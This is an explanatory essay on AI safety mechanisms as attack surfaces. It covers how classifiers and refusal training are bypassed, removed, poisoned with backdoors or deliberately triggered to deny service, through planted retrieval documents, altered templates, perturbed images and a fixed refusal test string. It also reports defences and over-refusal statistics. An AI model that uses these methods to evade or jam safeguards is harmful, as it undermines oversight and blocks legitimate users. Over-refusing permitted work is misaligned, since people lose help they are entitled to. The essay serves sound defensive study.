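# Safety mechanisms of AI models as attack surfaces in training, inference and model weights

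## Safeguards in a language-model system

Large language models are programs that write text and code and, increasingly, operate other software. Their developers add safeguards, which are components or training steps intended to stop a model from causing harm. Some safeguards train the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Nearly all of them process material that strangers supply, and several can cut a user off in the middle of a task. An attacker can therefore attack or exploit a safeguard instead of attacking the model. This makes safeguards part of the system's attack surface, which is the set of all points where an attacker can affect the system or extract information from it. The risk a safeguard adds depends on where it sits in the system, what it reads and what it can decide.

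### A request on its way through

When a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, the surrounding software combines the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's message and the page itself into one long text for the model. Any of these parts may contain hostile material. In a prompt injection, for example, someone plants a passage in a document or web page, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction rather than as content to summarise.

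The first safeguard is usually a safety classifier, a separate model, often a small language model, that labels a request or a reply as allowed or disallowed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, connected services, search results and files. Content that the user never typed can therefore trigger them.

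How the system handles a flagged request depends on the subject. When the biology classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5.5, the system passes it to the less capable Opus 5, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright. Software that calls the model through Anthropic's API gets a substitute model only if its developer has set one up.

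A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, where the safeguard is refusal, the decision not to carry out a request. This decision comes from the model's weights rather than a separate component. The weights are billions of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. For each input they produce activations, intermediate values that exist only while the model processes that text. Researchers can learn a good deal from activations, including the direction along which refused and accepted requests differ, called the refusal direction. Developers can also attach a probe, a very small classifier that works on activations instead of words.

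An output classifier checks the reply while the model is still writing it. It may stop the reply midway, but by then the first part is already on the user's screen. Some systems instead use an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request that prompted it.

The last safeguard is a log of exchanges, which the provider can keep and search later for patterns of misuse. This cannot undo an answer already given, but it can lead the provider to close an account or to update a classifier with machine-written variants of a newly observed attack, a practice known as rapid response. Anthropic lists such offline monitoring, access controls and the model's own safety training as layers alongside its classifiers. Security engineers call this layering defence in depth. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly study and deploy these combinations,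 but attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

### The model on its way to the user

Most of these components learned their behaviour from data. The main model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. A filter can serve as a safeguard at this stage by selecting which candidate documents the model will learn from.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples to adjust its weights. For safety, they pair harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests that sound alarming with proper answers. They also include attacks in the training examples, a technique called adversarial training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as almost ubiquitous in state-of-the-art models.

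In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that rate well. People can do the scoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, mentions crowd workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model. A judge model, a language model that scores or approves another model's output, can score far more answers than people can. Its scores influence every conversation the finished model will have, although it reads only the answers it scores and blocks no users.

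Refusal training is stored in the model's weights, while the classifiers and the log run on the provider's servers. The provider of a closed-weight model sells access without releasing the weights, so every request has to pass the classifiers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and change its parameters. The download doesn't include the classifiers or the log, so the model runs without them unless the new operator adds some. It does include the refusal training, but the new operator can remove that by fine-tuning. A provider can also easily remove the outer safeguards from its own model. Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards.

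Developers of open-weight models disclose little about how they deal with this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares their technical reports and finds that those for three models (gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4) contain about a paragraph on data filtering or safety fine-tuning. None of the reports mentions training designed to make safeguards survive tampering. Some developers may do more than they publish.

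### Error rates and the threshold

A classifier outputs a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system acts. The true positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches, and the false negative rate is the share it misses, so the two add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs but also blocks more harmless ones, so reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

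The rates mean little until one knows how rare harmful requests are. Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful, and a classifier with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It stops 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which makes 9,990. Of its 10,940 blocks, 950 are correct: about 9%. Writing *p* for the harmful share of traffic, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

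share of blocks that are correct = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

Because *p* is tiny, most of the denominator comes from harmless requests that were flagged. A classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful requests would raise the share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, with everything else unchanged, would raise it to 49%.

In a few subjects, developers tolerate around ten wrong blocks for every right one because allowing a dangerous query can do more harm than blocking a legitimate one. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this would frustrate legitimate users, but that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and holding back the whole model would have delayed access for everyone by weeks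 or months.

The company similarly sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past the safeguards. If a jailbreak gets only slightly past the classifier's boundary, the attacker gains access to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

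Anthropic made both kinds of adjustment to Fable 5's safeguards within weeks. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cyber safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged benign coding and debugging more often. In August, it rewrote the biology classifier's rules to exempt benign uses, retrained the classifier, and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. The company checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish a false negative rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

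### Constitutional Classifiers

These rules come from a method that Anthropic published in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that names permitted and restricted content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, then replies to them. The team created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and combining them with known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added harmless text from outside contractors to limit false positives. To cover a new danger, a developer edits the rules and repeats the process.

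This produced two classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the estimate crosses the threshold. Because a stopped reply cannot resume, the team gradually shifted training from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far. To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was an increase in false positives of at most 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

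The tests covered two builds, whose results are easy to confuse. The first, a prototype, put robustness ahead of everything else. An estimated 183 active participants in a bounty programme spent more than 3,000 hours trying to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports obtained all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which ruled it out as a product.

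The better-known figures come from a later build, aimed at chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks that its training had not covered to under 5%, from 86% with refusal training alone. It also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computing. The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. The protection was not complete. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject.

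To see how much of the protection came from the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty prompts against different set-ups. Refusal training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding the input classifier brought it to 2%, and adding the output classifier to 0.5%. The 16% starting rate is low, probably because participants had reworded many of the questions until they were barely harmful, so the sample is a poor guide to absolute risk. The results still suggest why a developer would add classifiers to a model that already refuses harmful requests.

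Those numbers are for an earlier design, in which each classifier read only its own side of the conversation. Further testing found attacks that exploited this division. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, the paper added a lighter first stage, which in the final design is a probe on activations that the model computes anyway. The probe screens all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to the second-stage classifier. The final decision is based on a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). Because the first stage escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, it can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users.

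| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the firmest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, against 23.7% for the original. The drop in refusals is smaller than it looks. Anthropic compares 0.05% with the 0.38% of January 2025, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. On robustness, the older design's rate would have produced between three and four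 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. Finding one is encouraging, but the count is small. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The rate includes both correct and incorrect flags. It amounts to 500 flags per million requests, half the number of harmful requests in the worked example above. Either questions about weapons of mass destruction are much rarer than 0.1% of real traffic, which seems likely, or the system misses at least half of them. The published figures do not include the share of flags that were correct.

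Anthropic has since applied the design to cybersecurity. On Claude Fable 5.1, a probe flags traffic related to cybersecurity and escalates it to a second classifier, which uses the probe's result along with its own to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, a flagged request then goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but it has kept a wide safety margin and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work.

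## When a safeguard counts as an attack surface

A classifier that blocks some harmless work at random is a nuisance, but it becomes useful to an attacker who can choose whose work it blocks. Account lockout on websites has the same problem. Many sites lock an account after a few wrong passwords to stop strangers from guessing the right one. Willison (2004) pointed out that this also lets a stranger who knows only the username lock out the account's owner.

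MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, describes how account lockout could be exploited on eBay, which displayed the username of the highest bidder. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could lock that user's account by entering three wrong passwords, then place a bid that the locked-out user could not answer. The lockout worked as its developers intended, and MITRE identifies the security feature itself as the weakness.

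### The argument and its premises

The same thing can happen with any safeguard that meets three conditions:

1. It reads, or learns from, material that an attacker can influence.
2. It has authority to block, score or change something.
3. It gives the wrong answer on some inputs.

Anyone who can supply a safeguard's inputs can trigger its actions for their own purposes if it cannot distinguish those inputs from a real threat. For example, an account lockout responds to failed logins from anyone, so a rival can lock a user out by repeatedly entering wrong passwords, which the system treats as an attempted break-in.

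Safeguards around language models often meet all three conditions. One example is a guardrail for an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. The guardrail can be a second language model that approves or blocks each action before the agent takes it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Shield to Target* that such a guardrail reads web pages and files directly from outside sources, and that the agent can't safely proceed until the guardrail responds.

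*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models refuse to help people who defend computer systems. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and 34.3% of requests about malware analysis. They refused requests containing vocabulary associated with attacks 2.72 times as often as neutral ones, even when the context was defensive. They also refused more often when users said they had authorisation. Mistaken refusals like these follow a pattern, so an attacker can exploit them.

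A wrong answer from one component may not harm anyone. *Learned-Database Systems Security* (2022), which examines databases with machine-learning components, therefore considers first whether an attacker can choose a component's inputs and skew its predictions, and then how the skewed predictions affect the whole system. With a language model, the harm depends largely on whose session the attacker's text reaches, since a user who provokes a refusal in their own chat inconveniences only themselves.

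Each premise can be false for a particular safeguard. Developers have the most control over a safeguard's training data. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) notes that careful curation and secure storage can prevent attacks through this data. Keeping hostile material away from a running safeguard is much harder, because the safeguard usually has to inspect it. Developers can still keep one user's material out of another user's session.

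A safeguard that only keeps records has no authority, so an attacker gains little by triggering it. It gains authority once the provider closes accounts automatically based on those records, because an attacker can then use it to lock people out. The first stage of Anthropic's cascade also gained authority. At first it could only escalate an exchange, but it was replaced by a probe whose score counts towards the final decision.

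The premise about errors is false only when a safeguard can check exactly what matters. A correctly implemented rule that an agent may not write outside one folder comes close. The account lockout doesn't, even if it never miscounts, because a failed login is only a sign of an attack. Developers can limit the damage from lockouts. MITRE recommends basing them on the visitor's IP address as well as the username, and OWASP's *WSTG*, a guide to testing web applications, suggests that a lock of 5 to 30 minutes may be a good compromise.

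### Five kinds of attack

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classified attacks on learned filters long before chatbots were common. It separated attacks that alter a filter's training from attacks that exploit the errors the filter already makes. It also separated attacks that let hostile items in from attacks that keep harmless items out. Its example of an attack that keeps harmless items out is a merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

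That scheme leaves out two things that matter for language models. An attacker who holds a model's weights can take its refusal training out altogether. An attacker can also study a safeguard's decisions to find out how it works, much as *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes attackers who query a model in order to extract it. With these added, there are five kinds of attack:

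| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | A way to send inputs to the safeguard | Harmful material gets through |
| Removal | Control of the weights or the surrounding software | The safeguard stops working |
| Corruption | Influence over its training | The safeguard makes errors of the attacker's choosing |
| Deliberate triggering | A way to put material in front of it during someone else's task | A harmless request fails or a task stops |
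| Learning from decisions | A way to submit inputs and observe the outcome | Information about the safeguard or what it protects |

One attack can combine several of these, and people often confuse them. For example, the programme of CanSecWest (2025), a security conference, listed a talk on moderation rules that become attack vectors, but most of the talk's description is about ways to get past the rules. A successful bypass shows that a rule is weak, but not that the rule created a new danger.

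### The test for added exposure

A safeguard has created a danger if the harm would be impossible in the same system, with the same users, without that one safeguard. Such harm is called added exposure.

An ordinary jailbreak fails this test because the attacker gets an answer that an unguarded model would have given anyway, so the safeguard has done no harm. A forced refusal passes because it exploits a false positive, which couldn't occur without a safeguard. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) distinguishes jailbreaks, which exploit a safeguard's false negatives, from its own attacks, which exploit false positives to deny service to legitimate users. Even without a safeguard, an attacker might have other ways to stop the victim's work, such as a prompt injection that distracts the model. In that case, the safeguard adds exposure only to the extent that it makes stopping the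 work easier or more reliable.

Corruption is harder to judge. If an attacker poisons a classifier so that it blocks harmless requests, the classifier has added exposure, for the same reason as with a forced refusal. If the poisoning instead creates a backdoor that lets one attacker through, he gains nothing by the test, because he could have done the same things with no classifier in place. But the operator is worse off than with no classifier, because she believes that it works. Barreno and colleagues similarly point out that users of learned security systems may abandon them after noticing a failure, but that the risks can be greater if nobody notices.

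False assurance from a safeguard affects an operator's decisions. Anthropic relied on its strict biology classifier when it released Claude Fable 5. If someone had secretly corrupted that classifier, the company would have released the model relying on protection it didn't have. It is better to count this misplaced trust as a separate harm and keep the test's comparison narrow. If we widened the test to consider what the operator would have done without the safeguard, every biology jailbreak of Fable 5 would also count as added exposure, since Anthropic would otherwise have held the model back, and the test would no longer distinguish the cases. The harm from misplaced trust is likely to be greater with a backdoor than with a jailbreak. A developer can pay testers to look for jailbreaks and estimate roughly how often they succeed, whereas a classifier with a backdoor can perform normally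 in every test that lacks the trigger.

Removing refusal from an open-weight model also fails the test, because it restores an unprotected state. Refusal training only changes how much an attacker must spend to reach that state. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that the fine-tuning needed to remove refusal is cheap once attackers have access to a model. If so, refusal training adds little protection against them, but it doesn't help them either.

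*Beyond Refusal* (2026) tested how well models analyze software vulnerabilities, comparing originals that kept their refusal training with descendants that had lost it. The originals were often better at shallow diagnosis when prompts were worded neutrally. The altered models became more competitive when prompts explicitly mentioned security or when the task required working code.

Whether a safeguard's decisions add exposure depends on what they reveal. The testing company iBeta warns that if a site locks only real accounts, a stranger can learn which usernames exist. The lockout causes that leak, so it counts as added exposure. Information that only helps an attacker get past the safeguard does not count, because without the safeguard there would be nothing to get past.

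### Scanners that open hostile files

Antivirus software shows that a safeguard can be dangerous because of what it reads. A scanner has to unpack and interpret each file it inspects, which takes complicated code. Ormandy (2016), a researcher at Google, published several critical flaws in the scanning engine that Symantec used across its products. The engine ran with the highest privileges on the computer and examined files as they arrived, so an attacker could take over a machine by emailing it a file, even if the recipient never opened the message. The flaws affected 17 products for large organisations and eight for consumers and small businesses (Fortune, 2016).

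This passes the test for added exposure because the same file would have sat unopened in the inbox on a computer without the scanner. Ormandy called antivirus software "a significant tradeoff in terms of increasing attack surface" and urged administrators to consider that before deploying it.

Attackers have exploited a flaw of this sort in Barracuda's Email Security Gateway, an appliance that filters an organisation's mail. The flaw was in the module that first screens attachments, according to The Record's *Barracuda Networks issue added to CISA vulnerability list*. The security firm Mandiant linked the attacks to a group with suspected ties to China that used the appliances for espionage. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) dates the first attacks to October 2022 or earlier, about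 seven months before Barracuda announced the flaw. In its notice *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA passed on the company's advice that customers replace affected appliances immediately.

An attacker can also turn a scanner against its owner even when its code has no flaws. Many scanners look for signatures, byte patterns typical of known malware. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues inferred these signatures automatically from antivirus software in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017). An earlier version of the work, *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016), describes how an attacker could then use the scanner to attack the user's data. This combines two kinds of attack from the table, since the attacker learns what the scanner reacts to and then triggers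 it on purpose.

### Is the claim trivial?

Every component adds attack surface, including login pages and photo viewers, so the claim that safeguards do too is hardly worth making unless they add risks that other components don't. The Symantec case partly supports the objection that safeguards are no different from other software, because its flaws were programming mistakes that a photo viewer could also contain. Learned safeguards, however, have two weaknesses that ordinary software mostly lacks.

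A learned safeguard, such as a classifier, always has errors that an attacker can search for. A classifier's errors come from the boundary it has learned and the threshold its developer has chosen. Symantec could remove a mistake from its parsing code, but retraining a classifier moves the boundary and still leaves errors on both sides. An attacker can test variations on an input, and may not need the real target to do so. Zhou and colleagues used one open-source model to develop inputs that slow a guardrail down, and the inputs also worked on eight others. A provider can limit suspicious queries sent to its own service, but it can't see a search on someone else's computer.

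The other weakness is that many learned safeguards take training data from outsiders. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied a filter that an organisation regularly retrains on the mail it receives. Their attacker could only send messages that the filter would learn as spam. He filled them with ordinary words, which the filter then learned to associate with spam. Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. When the attacker knew a good deal about a particular email, a more focused version of the attack kept that email out of the inbox 90% of the time.

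The figure of 1% understates the size of the broad attack, because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the mail, they contained over six times as many words as all the original messages together. One of the team's defences, which tested how each message affected the filter before training on it, greatly weakened the broad attack.

Similar attacks work on systems that write their own rules. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) manipulated software that generates filters against new computer worms, so that it cut off the network it was supposed to protect. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) describe attackers who craft a file to exploit weaknesses in an antivirus vendor's signatures, then submit it with false usage data through the vendor's normal channels. They report that a real attack of this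 kind led Microsoft's antivirus automation to flag three harmless programs as malicious, including a printer installer. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct it.

The objection therefore holds for a safeguard with fixed rules and no outside training data, because such a safeguard has much the same risks as other software. But when a developer updates a safety classifier through rapid response, the updates start from attacks that outsiders wrote, so the objection doesn't hold.

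## Triggering refusals to block legitimate users

A denial-of-service attack makes a service unusable for its intended users. The familiar kind floods a server with more traffic than it can handle. Safeguards allow another kind, in which an attacker adds text to someone else's harmless request and causes a classifier or model to reject it, while the system keeps running. The attacker needs only a way to add the text and a false positive from the safeguard.

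### Altered prompt templates

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, which first appeared in October 2024, measures how well this works. It considers a user whose chat program wraps each question in a stored template before sending it to the server. The attacker changes the template, either through a flaw in the program or by tricking the user into downloading a doctored one. Every question the user then sends includes a short piece of the attacker's text.

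The paper finds effective text by starting from an openly harmful request and repeatedly swapping and deleting words, keeping versions that still trigger the safeguard but are shorter and look less harmful. Adding about 30 characters of ordinary English words to the end of a request caused Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta releases with open weights, to block 97% of harmless prompts, which ranged from short general questions to programming and mathematics. Newer classifiers did no better than older ones. With the text at a random position in the prompt, the first Llama Guard blocked 54% of requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 84%.

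Those figures assume that the attacker has the classifier's weights. An attacker who could only send queries still blocked 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3, but 53% on GPT-3.5 and 16% on GPT-4o. Text developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time. The paper says GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons step by step, which is doubtful, since that model answers without a separate reasoning stage. All of these models are now old, and the paper did not test a recent commercial classifier.

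The paper's other method is to poison the fine-tuning data. Ten harmless questions paired with refusals made GPT-3.5 refuse 57% of harmless prompts. Twenty examples that tied refusal to an innocuous trigger sentence raised this to 78%, but only for prompts that contained the sentence. GPT-4o refused 2% and 13% of prompts in the same two tests.

An attacker who can rewrite files on someone's computer could break the chat program directly. Triggering refusals instead mainly makes the attack harder to detect, because the user is likely to blame the provider. Attacks through shared documents are more worrying because they require no access to the victim's machine.

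### Planted documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they look things up before they answer, for example in a company's help pages or on the web. The system converts the question and all the documents into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It then passes the few closest documents to the model along with the question. Anyone who can post a review, file a support ticket or publish a web page may therefore be able to get text into a stranger's query.

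*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single document planted in the database of a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system can stop the system from answering a chosen question. A business might do this to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. A refusal attracts less suspicion than a false answer because it contains nothing to fact-check and chatbots often refuse requests.

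The "blocker" document has two parts. The first repeats the expected question so that the system retrieves the document. The second is a string of word fragments. The attacker changes one fragment at a time, queries the system, and keeps changes that move the answer closer to a refusal. This requires no knowledge of the model, but each blocker took roughly 5,000 queries on average (about 160 rounds of 32 variants), which an operator could notice.

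The system retrieved the blocker for its target question over 97% of the time and never for any other question. On six small open-weight models, blockers designed to trigger a safety refusal prevented answers to 31% to 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered. When transferred to larger models, they succeeded at most 13% of the time. In a small trial directly against GPT-4o, blockers prevented an answer to one question in ten.

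Safeguards cause only part of this. Blockers designed to make the model say it lacked information worked about as well (31% to 69%), and a model without any safety training could give that answer too. Safeguards therefore add less exposure than the headline rates suggest. Shafran and colleagues also found that Llama-2-7B, the most easily jammed of three small models, ranked as the most trustworthy on DecodingTrust, a safety benchmark. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but it makes sense that a model quicker to refuse is easier to push into refusing.

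*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that relies directly on refusal training. The attacker plants texts that contain a plainly harmful request and draw the model's attention to it, so that the model refuses the whole query. The attacker doesn't need to query the target. On HotpotQA, a collection of 5.2 million texts, the attack blocked between 65% and 97% of the targeted questions across eight models. On two other collections, it blocked about a quarter of the questions put to GPT-4.

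The HotpotQA results may overstate the attack's effectiveness, because this set-up was already prone to refusing. Suo and colleagues had first excluded the 43% of questions that the system failed to answer even without an attack. They also stress that the text they planted made up at most 0.112% of a collection, but in a collection of 2.7 million texts that is about 3,000 documents, or one for each targeted question. An attacker who knows how the system retrieves documents can plant fewer by writing one text for each group of similar questions.

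*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) aims to trigger evasive answers instead of open refusals. These would be harder to spot, since an operator who counts refusals would see nothing unusual.

Images can carry the same attack. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made slight changes to harmless photographs so that guard models, which screen images and text together, flagged them as unsafe. The attacker posts the pictures publicly and waits for people to use them, without knowing what they will ask. At the larger of two limits on how much a picture could be changed, the four guard models rejected between 76% and 86% of realistic requests that included such a picture. The attacker could also choose which category of harm the guard model reported. On the vision version of Llama Guard 3, about 80% of attempts produced a false label of violent crime, which matters if a provider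 suspends accounts based on such labels. But the pictures rarely worked on guard models other than the one whose weights the attacker had used to make them, with success rates below 4%.

### Why a clean test set misses the attack

Suppose a company's support chatbot receives 20,000 harmless queries a day, each from a different user. Someone plants a document that the system retrieves for 5% of these queries, and the model refuses to answer whenever it reads the document. The system then refuses 1,000 legitimate users a day.

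Suppose also that the company regularly measures its false positive rate on a fixed set of harmless queries with clean documents, and that the rate is 0.5%. It remains 0.5% after the attack because the planted document is not in the test set. Write *r* for the share of queries that retrieve the document, *s* for the share of those that end in a refusal because of it, and *f* for the ordinary false positive rate:

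share of harmless queries refused = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r* × *s*) × *f*

With *r* = 5%, *s* = 100% and *f* = 0.5%, the live system refuses about 5.5% of harmless queries, or 1,095 a day, which is eleven times the rate expected from the test. If the document triggered refusals only 60% of the time, the system would still refuse about 700 harmless queries a day.

The 5% is the most generous assumption here. A blocker tied to one exact question reaches that share only if the question is very common, as one about resetting a password might be on a support site. Shafran and colleagues left open whether a single document could block a whole class of questions. A business that wants to hide one embarrassing answer would need a much smaller share.

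### Claude's test string

Anthropic's documentation provided the most dependable way to make Claude refuse. Software built on Claude can receive a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. If a classifier stops the reply partway, the software receives a partial answer and a refusal code but no explanation. Anthropic published a fixed test string that always produced this result, so that developers could check how their software handled it without writing a harmful prompt.

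The string also worked when someone else had written it. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, an attacker could place it in a user input field, a document the system would later retrieve, or tool output such as an error log. In a group chat, one participant could stop the model for everyone.

Every later message in the conversation also failed, because a chatbot normally resends the whole conversation, including the string, with each new message. The refusals continued until the software removed the string or started a new conversation.

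Automated reviews had a worse problem, because someone submitting a file could escape review by triggering a safeguard. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a system that uses Claude to assess submitted documents or source code. A string hidden in a footer or a comment could end the run before any checks took place, and the record could look like a normal completion. Frichette reports that the string has also turned up in malware.

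Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their own work. Aphyr, a blogger fed up with machine-written spam, added it to every page of his site, and Claude ended the chat when he asked about a page. The method was unreliable because Claude often read a stored copy of a page rather than the current one, and it ignored the string in some parts of a page. The string also blocked ordinary readers who wanted help with an article, although a site owner has more right to do that than a stranger who plants text in someone else's database.

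Anthropic had patched Claude by May 2026 so that the string no longer produces the refusal. Frichette called the problem an integration risk rather than a vulnerability in Claude. That seems too kind to Anthropic, because every developer would have had to filter the string separately, whereas Anthropic fixed the problem with one change. The system recognised the string correctly, so the refusal was not a classifier error. Like an account lockout, it was triggered by a signal without any check on who had sent it. A test setting outside the prompt, available only to the developer's software, could have served the same purpose more safely.

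### Over-blocking without an attacker

Safeguards also block many harmless requests even when no attacker is involved. Shafran and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question triggered its filter for sexually explicit content.

Claude Fable 5 is a larger and more deliberate case. In its June 2026 launch announcement, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags and counts whole sessions, so it is not a false positive rate and cannot be compared directly with the 5% in the example above. The system told users whenever it passed a flagged request to the weaker model.

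Another of the model's safeguards covered the development of frontier language models and was at first invisible to users. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that this was the wrong tradeoff and that it would make the safeguard visible. Users who cannot tell that a safeguard has intervened have no reason to report it, which makes false positives harder to find.

Accidental over-blocking depends on the subject of a request. At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier affected people asking about symptoms or lab results as well as professional biologists. Anthropic could find these errors in ordinary traffic and reduce them by retraining, as it did in August. Anthropic says that everyday health questions now get through far more often, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Retraining is less effective against an attacker, who can search for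 new errors.

The two problems also make each other worse. A classifier with a wide safety margin reacts to more kinds of text, so an attacker has more ways to trigger it. Since Anthropic's checks cover search results and files, a document on a sensitive subject could in principle switch someone else's conversation to the weaker model. Users accustomed to false alarms are less likely to suspect an attack. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* expects Anthropic to keep its aggressive approach even as it reduces false positives, so false alarms will probably still make attacks somewhat harder to notice.

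### Defences and their costs

Researchers have tested several ways to weaken the attacker's text before it can do damage. One detects gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

| Defence | Tested by | Effect on the attack | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter documents by perplexity | Shafran and colleagues | Average score of 291 for blockers, 16 for clean documents | Misses planted text that reads naturally |
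| Rephrase the user's question | Shafran and colleagues | Success falls to 16% or less | 5–14% of questions lose their answer, 6–10% gain one |
| Retrieve ten documents instead of three | Shafran and colleagues | Success falls from 72% to 26% on one model, 60% to 51% on another | Longer prompts, which may not fit |
| Train the model to ignore instructions in documents (SecAlign) | Shafran and colleagues | Success falls from 25–60% to 5–20% | The model may ignore legitimate instructions |
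| Alter prompts at random or add protective text | *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* | Success stays at 40% or more | Classifier catches under 30% of harmful requests and blocks over 10% of harmless ones |
| Smooth images before checking them | Shi and colleagues | Success falls from 78% to 61% | Loses some image detail |

Perplexity filtering has the best results in the table, but it is also the easiest defence for attackers to plan around. Suo and colleagues already optimise some of their planted texts to read naturally. SecAlign is more promising because it addresses the model's tendency to follow text in documents, although the test used only 20 questions. A similar method, StruQ, stopped most planted instructions but made the optimised blockers more successful in most of the tests. Altering prompts to protect a classifier is a poor choice because the classifier then misses most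 harmful requests.

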